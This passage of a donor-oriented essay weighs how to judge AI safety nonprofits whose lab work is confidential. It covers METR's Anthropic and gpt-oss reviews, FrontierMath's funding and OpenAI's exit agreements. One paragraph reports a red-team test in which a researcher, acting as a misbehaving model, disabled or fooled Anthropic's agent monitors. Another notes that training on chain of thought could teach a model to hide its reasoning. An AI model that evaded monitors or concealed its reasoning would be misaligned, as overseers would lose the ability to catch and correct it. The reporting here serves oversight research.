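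Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, the required increase in labor is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so tripling progress takes nine times the labor. This gave Cotra a range of about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current figure might be around ten. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average in informal Slack emoji polls.

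The match is interesting, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The calculation also starts from the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it can't serve as a check on that claim.

METR disclosed two other facts that matter to donors. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this, so there was no finding to redact, but many donors would have cared more about that check than about the main estimate. METR also reported that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

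### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A private version, which METR read for its companion review, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and it thought "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two".

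The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the most important part of the private report, which was that Anthropic wasn't sure it was below a threshold in its own safety policy. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of only the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below that threshold.

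Neither a careful nor a charitable reader of the public version could have noticed that the sentence about exceeding two was missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz came away from that version moderately reassured, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it." He also fairly praised the company for disclosing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose.

Outsiders learned of the difference from METR's review, so METR clearly influenced what the public knows. Its influence on Anthropic is much harder to judge. In early November, days before METR published, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

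A donor can't be sure from this that pressure from METR changed Anthropic's position. METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company for eleven weeks before the first filing, but three months of further progress would also have moved Anthropic's estimate, and a company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to disclose a risk before someone else does. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If Anthropic's leaders already believed what METR found, the assessment may have changed only what the company said publicly.

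The dates also leave it unclear whether METR's earlier advice influenced Anthropic. In a May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress and criticized it for ignoring partial acceleration. By August, Anthropic was estimating partial acceleration and had at least one leading indicator of it. Anthropic appears to have taken the advice, but its July policy contained a threshold for acceleration, so it would have needed such an estimate even without METR's review. METR may or may not have helped shape that policy.

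### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra thinks people can't write good safety standards until they share an understanding of how large the risk of losing control of AI currently is, what companies do about it and how well that works. In Cotra's view, this understanding doesn't exist yet, so outside groups should spend less effort on approving or rejecting the labs' claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do.

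Outsiders learn little from a verdict without details. If an evaluator reports only that a lab's monitoring is adequate, a second lab can't copy the monitoring, and a university researcher can't explain why it might fail. Cotra notes that competing companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately, and that their researchers learn a good deal from each other's published reports. Scientists outside the industry also have different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a lab's employees do from moving fast.

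Cotra thinks readers will generally have to believe that METR isn't lying about what it saw, but should be able to form their own view of what it means. She concedes that intellectual property and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader's interpretation of that report would still be "about as good as mine." The November assessment fell well short of that standard, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

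Anthropic says the missing details could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason for this assessment. Cotra wants labs to learn from each other's published evidence. Everyone is safer if they learn how to monitor their models, but the race speeds up if they learn which changes to training made a competitor's research twice as productive. An estimate of algorithmic progress may help both people judging the danger and people trying to catch up, and there may be no way to publish it only for the first group.

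The same reason is much weaker for the sentence missing from the August report. A rival would gain very little from learning that Anthropic might have passed a factor of two, especially since Anthropic had already announced that the figure was significant and below two. The public would have learned that Anthropic had possibly crossed a safety threshold. Evidence about monitoring and other safeguards also seems easier to share than evidence about training, though some of it could help an attacker, as Anthropic has said.

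A British House of Commons committee has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, in a request made on November 27 that the company refused on December 4. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

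The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print, but said it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since a rival would pay a great deal for some of what METR saw. But it had already trusted a small outside team with the material, and one member of that team was considering a job at the company, so it evidently doesn't think every outside reader is too great a risk.

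## What came out when private advice and private deals were later disclosed?

METR published a description of its advice on an OpenAI model once OpenAI had approved it. OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark became a scandal after a contractor complained, and OpenAI's exit agreements were leaked. These cases aren't a random sample of hidden work, because organizations tend to publish advice when both sides are fairly happy with how it went, and people tend to expose deals when they feel wronged by them. Probably nobody will write up a case where a lab thanked its adviser and changed nothing. The disclosed cases are therefore examples of what hidden work sometimes contains, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

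### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. A lab can't take such a model back after release, so OpenAI first tested what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published on August 5, 2025, describes how its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether the retrained copies would reach "High", a threshold for dangerous abilities in OpenAI's safety policy.

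On October 23, eleven weeks after that paper, METR (2025) published a summary of the advice it had given on the method. METR had worked under an NDA, and OpenAI had to approve the summary. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that improved its tests or added new ones, and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

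METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test could strongly affect whether a model counted as High.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did, by METR's account | METR's verdict |
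|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Reran all models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overestimated performance | Implemented |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change as the model gets more computation at test time | Published this for one test | Implemented |
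| State what computing power, expertise and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined the attacker in its paper | Implemented |
| Report how often the model refused, before and after retraining, to separate refusal from inability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

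METR gave only totals for the other 11 recommendations. By its count, OpenAI implemented three, bringing the total to eight of 17. OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for additional evaluations. It did not adopt METR's one suggestion about safeguards, which METR had ranked as low priority and which fell outside the final version of OpenAI's guidelines.

OpenAI told its side in the model card, a technical document about the model and its safety tests. OpenAI had also consulted SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang, and it counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers together. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent, and gave reasons for declining the other three:

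- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best, on every evaluation. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little more from it.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.
- OpenAI also declined to calculate how far an open model could fill in for closed models that refuse dangerous requests. The closed models had seldom refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it thought the comparison would reveal little.

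The card doesn't attribute these to particular reviewers. The refusals probably concerned other people's advice, since METR reported at least partial action on all six of its urgent items.

The two sets of figures don't quite match. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six urgent items gives 11, not 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions. METR also wrote that the model card credits OpenAI with adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the only nine in the card's account of outside feedback is the number of urgent items adopted from all three reviewers. These discrepancies are small, but nobody could have noticed them if the two organizations had published only a sentence thanking each other.

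The disagreement about the criteria for High matters more, because this was the one urgent item that still worried METR. OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented and wrote that it had clarified the criteria, so anyone who read only its account would have thought the issue was settled. METR disagreed. OpenAI had told it only that such decisions rest on "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

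At OpenAI's request, METR also removed mentions of differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version from its discussion of the criteria. OpenAI considers its unpublished drafts confidential. METR said that its conclusions hadn't changed, and there is no reason to doubt it. But outsiders who want to see an adviser's effect most need a comparison of drafts, as METR's two reviews of Anthropic's February risk report showed.

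Before OpenAI published the model card, a donor had no particular reason to think METR had influenced gpt-oss. The October summary should have raised that donor's estimate of METR's influence on OpenAI's testing considerably, because OpenAI itself confirmed specific changes, such as the new training data. Labs like to be seen listening to outsiders, and OpenAI had set the scope so that most of the advice it received would be fairly easy to follow. Still, it's hard to see why OpenAI would invent such a detailed list that included advice it had rejected.

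The summary should have changed the donor's mind much less about whether METR influenced the release itself. METR's recommendations reached OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. On ProtocolQA, every model that OpenAI tested scored below the median expert's 42%. METR had helped make the test more demanding, and the model still fell below the threshold. If it had exceeded the threshold, the advice might have stopped a release that OpenAI could never have reversed. That possibility is a good reason to fund such work, but this case can't show that OpenAI would have stopped the release.

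### One line in a donor report

Donors usually get far less than this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, lists the gpt-oss summary among METR's recent work. It covers METR's policy advice to labs in one sentence, stating that METR had continued to help AI companies write their safety policies. METR didn't name the companies or describe its advice or any changes they had made. It was seeking around $5 million for each of its three main workstreams, and it listed more policy advice among the "opportunistic" projects it hoped to pursue in 2026.

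In the same passage, METR mentioned that its staff had contributed to two public standards, one on what labs should disclose about their evaluations and one on the independence of outside evaluators. Critics can read and object to these standards, as Bak-Coleman has done with the one on evaluators, but they can't do the same with private comments on a lab's draft policy.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, doesn't mention policy advice to labs. METR may have given less advice while it worked on the Frontier Risk Report, or it may have given as much as before and left it out. Its confidentiality policy covers policy projects as well as models, so the omission is only weak evidence of which happened.

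METR was much more open about its tests. It told donors that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to catch misbehavior by its AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. The finding is impressive, but METR's short account doesn't include what Anthropic did about it, which matters more than the test result to a donor who pays for influence.

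Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers, writes on its website that it advises "AI companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic" on risks from misaligned agents. Redwood names two labs there but does not describe its advice to the companies. The example it gives is a public paper that it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute.

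Redwood evidently remains free to criticize the labs it advises. Its site links to a blog post titled "We don't understand whether GDM intentionally trains on CoT". GDM is Google DeepMind, and CoT is a model's chain of thought. Training on it could teach a model to hide its reasoning, so a lab might want Redwood's opinion on the practice. Yet the writers were surprised to find an apparent mention of it in a public safety report on Gemini 4. Other people at Redwood may have known and been unable to tell them, or advisers may sometimes know much less about a lab than donors imagine.

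In a report on its first year, Apollo Research (2024), which tests whether models deceive their developers, said that it was consulting on "the deceptive alignment section of an AI lab's RSP", but it didn't name the lab. An RSP, or responsible scaling policy, is one kind of safety policy, and a deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developer's aims. A donor could search the labs' published policies and might find the right section, but couldn't tell which words came from Apollo or whether the lab had rejected a much stricter draft.

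Six months later, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described the work only as advising frontier companies "on their safety frameworks". By then Apollo had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Part of its income came from commercial contracts with governments and labs, but Apollo didn't give amounts or say whether any lab had paid for policy advice. It was also seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists.

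All of these lines may be true, and some may understate important work. An NDA or a lack of space can prevent an organization from writing more. But a summary of the gpt-oss review in the same style would have read, "METR advised OpenAI on how to test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities." That would have been accurate whether OpenAI had adopted all 17 recommendations or none. A donor can fairly infer from such a line that the organization has some contact with a lab, and that somebody there thought its opinion worth asking for.

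Some organizations have begun to publish more. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced the results of a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months looking at OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of its models. Apollo promised public reports and "meta-transparency on our limits", which seems to mean openness about what it could not see or say.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Hidden funding can mislead donors even when an organization publishes all of its research. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. It isn't strictly a safety organization, because it takes no side on whether AI progress is good, but donors who worry about AI risk have long supported it.

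In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, scored less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a score that Fortune (2025) put at "a shade over 25%". On the same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI in earlier versions.

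The following month, a contractor for Epoch complained online that contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed NDAs, but those covered the problems themselves. The Decoder reported that, according to the complaint, most contributors had thought only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

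Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

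The contract therefore explains why the public didn't hear OpenAI's name in November, but not why Epoch AI told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling them all. In December, when it had permission to announce the partnership, it still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. An organization that blames an NDA for its silence may therefore have withheld more than the NDA required.

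The apology needed correcting. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had not seen a separate "hold-out set" of problems, which let Epoch check models independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set, and Epoch's formal statement confirmed that Epoch was "finalizing" it. OpenAI was also going to receive the set's 50 problems, though not their solutions. Besiroglu probably didn't mean to mislead anyone, but an outsider who relied on the apology would have thought the safeguard was already in place.

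Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some contributors were unconvinced, and one doubted that even a written promise would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Other critics argued that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. Researchers who can run a good benchmark on every experimental model learn which of their changes work, which gives them an advantage over competitors who see only occasional published scores. Mathematicians who thought they were helping the public watch for dangerous progress may therefore have sped up OpenAI's work.

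Epoch's defenders could reply that a difficult benchmark helps everyone understand how capable AI is becoming, and that someone had to pay for it. Epoch had approached several potential funders before it made a deal with OpenAI. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed o3's score was genuine, but Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems with secret solutions.

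Suppose a donor supported Epoch in early December 2024 because they wanted a measure of AI progress that no lab controlled. By the end of January, they should have considered the benchmark considerably less independent and the o3 result somewhat less certain. They should also have expected further donations to the benchmark to achieve less, because OpenAI was evidently willing to pay for it. They could reach all these conclusions without thinking that anyone had cheated. A donor who valued Epoch's research on computing power or energy use had little reason to reassess that research, except that they now had to wonder who else was paying Epoch.

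Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its website now lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients, with a short description of each project. The December donor could have learned most of what they needed to know from this list. However, Epoch may omit contracts worth less than $30,000, and it publishes amounts for its larger donations but not for its contracts with companies. Outsiders still have to guess what FrontierMath cost. One estimated between $400,000 and $2 million, partly from Epoch's job advertisements.

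At least one large donor knew all this and kept funding Epoch. In March 2025, two months after the apology, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and it has since given more than $34 million for other purposes. It may have decided that the episode was a communication mistake rather than a sign of deeper trouble, and it could make that judgment because the terms were public.

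### Agreements that former staff couldn't mention

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper, drawing on a leak, reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

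Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the threat should not have been in the documents (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). On May 23, OpenAI confirmed it was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Quartz reported one exception for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee.

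A non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism, restricts more than an ordinary NDA because it can stop a former employee from calling a safety policy weak even when the policy is on the company's website. METR now asks its staff to base their comments about labs on public information, but such a clause could restrict even those comments.

Donors had almost no way to find out about the agreement. It was between OpenAI and an individual, so it wouldn't have appeared among a nonprofit's contracts or in its list of funders. The nonprofit might not have known about it either. If a donor had asked a researcher whether they were free to criticize OpenAI, the researcher could not have given a full and honest answer without breaking the agreement. Donors also couldn't have told from a researcher's silence whether they were bound by the agreement or had no complaints.

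*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from soon after the leak, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list of former OpenAI staff included people at METR, Apollo Research and the British and American AI safety institutes. Not everyone listed had signed. Chris Painter of METR and Geoffrey Irving of the British institute, for example, reported that they had not. The post invited others who were free of the agreement to say so, so that the remaining silences would be more informative.

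Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, had signed an agreement with OpenAI that included a non-disparagement clause. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she reported that OpenAI had recently promised by email to release her from the clause, although the agreement said that only a document signed by both sides could change it. She had sold all her OpenAI shares the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She had always assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, but thought that signing it had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted labs to see that she kept agreements and could be trusted with confidential information.

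Her last point is awkward for donors because labs give access to evaluators who keep their promises, and that reliability could also have made a bad promise more effective.

Former employees' silence remained hard to interpret even after OpenAI started releasing them from their non-disparagement agreements. One received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning either. Others may not have thought to ask. Piper was still quite confident that OpenAI had released most people, having heard from many of them, and was not surprised that few had announced it. Anthropic has also had non-disparagement agreements with some people, and says they are free to disclose them.

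No public evidence shows that METR or Apollo softened a finding because of one of these agreements. One former OpenAI employee, who had also signed one, pointed out that people who evaluate labs or work on policy often avoid attacking particular companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. He still thought that OpenAI should never have used the agreements so widely or kept them secret.

In April 2024, a donor who noticed that former OpenAI staff at a nonprofit seldom criticized OpenAI might have taken this as mild evidence that the company was behaving well. In June, the donor should have given that silence almost no weight, and been slightly less confident in the nonprofit's independence until its staff said whether the exit agreement bound them. Barnes's statement should have restored much of that confidence in METR's case. But she didn't think the exit agreement had been the main obstacle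 to criticism of labs. She put more weight on ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts, and OpenAI's emails changed none of these.

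## How far should an uncheckable claim move a donor?

Fernhill tells its donor that it changed a frontier lab's plans, but that an NDA prevents it from explaining how. The donor has to weigh both the claim and the missing proof. Economists have studied missing proof since about 1980, mostly by asking why companies withhold facts from buyers and investors. They found that silence should count heavily against someone who could easily have spoken, and much less against someone who may have been unable to.

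### Why silence counts against anyone free to speak

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because the buyer will open the box and count, but he can be vague or leave the box unlabeled. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way might as well print the true number, even if he has no competitors.

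Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, imagines students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, observers assume everyone else has a 2.9, the average of those who stay silent. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by showing their grades too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which gives everyone above 2.45 a reason to show their grades, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues down to the bottom of the class.

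Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A donor can sensibly read a nonprofit's annual report the same way. If Fernhill lists its three best projects and the third is a blog post, the donor should assume that the fourth was no better, unless a contract prevented Fernhill from listing a better one.

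Both results depend on strong assumptions. Grossman's applies only to facts that a buyer can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's announcement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a claim that is hard to check, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A nonprofit's claim to have influenced a lab is more like the doctor's. Grossman shows that sellers who can't prove quality can offer a warranty instead, such as a carmaker's promise to pay for breakdowns. But a warranty works only if some later event shows whether the product was good, and Fernhill's donor may never see such an event.

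Milgrom acknowledges that the argument also assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." No donor can verify that statement from a nonprofit, whether or not it has signed an NDA.

### How an NDA changes the inference

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) modeled investors who can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. They found that managers then disclose only some of what they know.

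The effect is large. Suppose half of Smith's students never received a transcript and can't prove that they didn't. By the formula in his lecture, employers will treat every silent student as a 2.83 student, so students with transcripts will show them only if their average is higher than that. Those who withhold their transcripts average about 2.41. They gain because employers can't tell them apart from the students without transcripts, who average 3.0 and lose as a result.

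Smith notes that the same model can cover a manager who "is informed but cannot credibly convey their info", which is close to the position of a nonprofit under an NDA. The nonprofit may have excellent evidence but look the same to donors as one that has none.

Verrecchia (1983) explained silence differently. In his model, everybody knows that the manager has information, but disclosing it is costly. If showing a transcript sets a student back the equivalent of 0.4 grade points, students below 2.8 keep quiet and employers assume they average 2.4. As that loss grows, better and better news stays hidden, and above a certain level nobody discloses anything. A nonprofit that breaks an NDA could be sued or lose access to every later model, and either could easily outweigh a donation.

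The best explanation depends on what the NDA hides. When METR says it saw evidence inside Anthropic that it can't publish, donors know the evidence exists, so the cost of disclosure is the natural explanation. If the NDA hides the whole relationship, donors, like Dye's investors, don't know whether there is anything to disclose.

| Assumption behind unraveling | Nonprofit free to publish | Nonprofit under an NDA |
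|---|---|---|
| The silent party knows how good its news is | Partly: it knows what it advised, but not what the lab would have done anyway | Partly, for the same reason |
| The audience can check a disclosure | Documents can show contact and advice, but seldom influence | Only as far as the lab permits |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Nearly true, apart from staff time | False: it risks legal action and lost access |
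| The audience knows that there is something to disclose | Often true | False if the relationship is secret |
| The silent party wants the audience's good opinion | True if it needs donations | Less true if the lab pays for the work |

Even a nonprofit that is free to publish meets these assumptions only loosely. The apple seller has counted his apples, but Fernhill may not know whether it influenced the lab. A nonprofit's silence is therefore some evidence that it had little influence, but not proof that it had none.

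### What silence is worth

The figures in this calculation and the later ones are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often safety organizations influence labs. Say that 30 of 100 organizations have influence and the other 70 have none. Every influential organization that is free to prove its influence does so, but NDAs gag a share *g* of them. The 70 organizations without influence have nothing to prove and stay silent. The chance that a silent organization has influence is then

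0.3*g* / (0.3*g* + 0.7)

| Share of influential organizations under a gag | Silent organizations with influence | Silent organizations without influence | Chance of influence, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| 50% | 15 | 70 | about 18% |
| 90% | 27 | 70 | about 28% |

If no organization is bound by an NDA, Grossman's harsh conclusion holds and silence proves that an organization has no influence. If NDAs keep nine in ten influential organizations from disclosing their influence, silence only lowers the donor's estimate of the chance that an organization has influence from 30% to 28%. Silence never raises that estimate, so a donor should not count it in an organization's favor.

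The share *g* should also include organizations that are free to speak but can't prove anything. Since no document records what a lab would have done otherwise, this group may be large. A donor who thinks proof is rare for everyone should therefore hold silence against an organization only slightly, even if few NDAs are in force.

Sometimes the donor knows that a particular organization is under an NDA. If labs impose NDAs equally often on organizations with and without influence, knowing this returns the chance that the organization has influence to exactly 30%. In that case, the NDA explains the organization's silence but isn't evidence of influence. It would be some evidence if labs mainly imposed NDAs on organizations whose advice they took, but a lab might well require one before a first meeting, when it hasn't heard any advice yet.

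Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether silence leads people to suspect the worst. In their simple game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. If unraveling worked, senders would have disclosed nearly everything. Instead, they disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders who withheld more tended to have different beliefs about how receivers would act. On average, senders' beliefs were accurate, so they evidently knew that withholding could work.

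Donors probably get even less feedback than those receivers. If Fernhill's donor interprets its silence too generously, nobody will tell them a year later whether Fernhill had any influence to hide. Suppose half of influential organizations are bound by an NDA and a donor treats silence as no evidence at all. The donor will put a silent organization's chance of influence at 30% when it should be 18%, which overrates it by about 70%. The experiment may not transfer perfectly to donors, since professional grantmakers have more practice than most laboratory subjects and the experiment's senders had no NDA to blame. But an NDA gives donors a respectable reason to excuse silence, so it could easily make the mistake worse.

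### What a claim is worth

Fernhill does claim to have changed the lab's plans. Suppose 90% of influential organizations would make such a claim to a donor, as would 50% of the others. Out of 100 organizations, 30 of them influential, the claim would come from 27 with influence and 35 without. The chance that Fernhill has influence therefore rises from 30% to 27 in 62, or about 44%.

Assuming that half of the organizations without influence would claim some doesn't require assuming that they would lie. A lab's staff may thank an adviser warmly and then do what they had already planned. Strict internal secrecy can also leave whoever talks to donors with only a colleague's hopeful account.

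The result depends on the ratio between the two percentages, here 1.8. If organizations without influence made the claim as often as those with it, the chance would stay at 30%. If only 10% of organizations without influence made the claim, the chance would rise to about 79%. So a donor should ask how easily an organization with no influence could have made the same claim. Anyone who has attended a meeting can say that they advise labs on safety, but it is harder to say, before a safety policy appears, which section will change and why. If a contract permits that kind of detail, the donor should give it far more weight.

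On the same figures, an organization that makes no claim has only an 8% chance of influence. That estimate would be very unfair to an organization whose NDA forbids even making the claim. If the donor can confirm that restriction, they should go back to 30%.

A trusted reader is an independent person who sees the confidential evidence and reports whether it supports a claim. Suppose such a reader would confirm influence for 80% of the organizations that have it and mistakenly confirm it for 10% of those that don't. If the donor again starts with a 30% chance that the organization has influence, confirmation raises that chance to about 77%. A refusal to confirm lowers it to about 9%, which is just as useful to the donor.

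The donor also has to hear about the refusals, though. If Fernhill can hide an unfavorable reading and try another reader, one may eventually err in its favor. An organization without influence that can try three independent readers has a 27% chance of getting at least one confirmation. A donor who hears only about the success should then put the probability that Fernhill has influence at about 61%, rather than the 77% they would probably assign.

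Whether to give depends on these chances and on how much good the money would do elsewhere. Suppose a dollar given to an influential organization does three times as much good as a dollar given to the donor's best alternative, whose work is entirely public. Suppose also that a dollar given to an organization without influence does no good. The donor should then fund Fernhill if its chance of influence is more than one in three, and Fernhill's claim alone would be enough. If an influential organization did only twice as much good as the alternative, the chance would have to be more than one in two, and the donor would also need a reader's confirmation.

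### Two vouchers and one source

Donors often feel safer when two people recommend an organization. If two readers examined the evidence separately, their mistakes were unrelated, and both confirmed Fernhill's influence, the chance that it was real would rise from 30% to about 96%.

But suppose the second person didn't see the evidence and trusts the first. She will say the same thing whether or not Fernhill has any influence, so her recommendation adds nothing, and the chance stays at 77%. If the donor thinks it equally likely that she saw the evidence herself or repeated what she heard, the chance is about 85%.

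If both people heard the story from Fernhill's director, neither counts as a trusted reader, and their accounts add nothing to the director's own claim, which left the chance at 44%. The same would be true of ten people who had all heard it from the director. The donor should ask each person what they personally saw and who told them the rest.

People in a field this small are likely to share sources. If a donor recommended METR because the UK AI Security Institute funds it, that recommendation would largely duplicate the institute's own, even if both were right. Two readers who see the same file aren't fully independent either, because anything missing from the file will mislead both.

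### Ignore, discount or defer?

The simplest rule for a donor, to ignore claims they can't check and fund only work they can see, is unfair to organizations whose best work is secret. Under this rule, METR would have received no credit for its detailed advice on gpt-oss until it and OpenAI had published their accounts, although the advice was just as good before then. The donor loses too, because they would turn down Fernhill even when its chance of influence was above one in three, if the evidence for that chance was hidden.

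Ignoring such claims rewards organizations that publish. It gives organizations a reason to refuse restrictive contracts, as FAR.AI does, and to press labs for permission to speak. It also removes any incentive to sign an NDA as an excuse for having no results to show. However, the same rule pushes organizations toward work that donors can easily see. A benchmark with a website would count for more than three months spent persuading a lab's engineers to repair a monitor. If donors made secret work unaffordable for nonprofits, labs could still buy it from firms funded by fees.

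A donor can instead discount claims with a calculation like the one that gave 44%. This is fairer on average, but it treats an organization that transformed a lab's testing the same as one that mistook a polite email for evidence of influence. It is also unfair to organizations that are careful about what they claim. If Fernhill's director truthfully says she isn't sure whether the advice mattered, Fernhill may get less money than a rival whose director has no such doubts.

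Even discounted claims can bring in money. If organizations without influence learn this, more of them will make claims over time. Once 90% of them do, a claim is no longer evidence of influence, and the donor's estimate returns to 30%. Organizations with influence then have to find another way to stand out, and those under the strictest NDAs have the fewest options.

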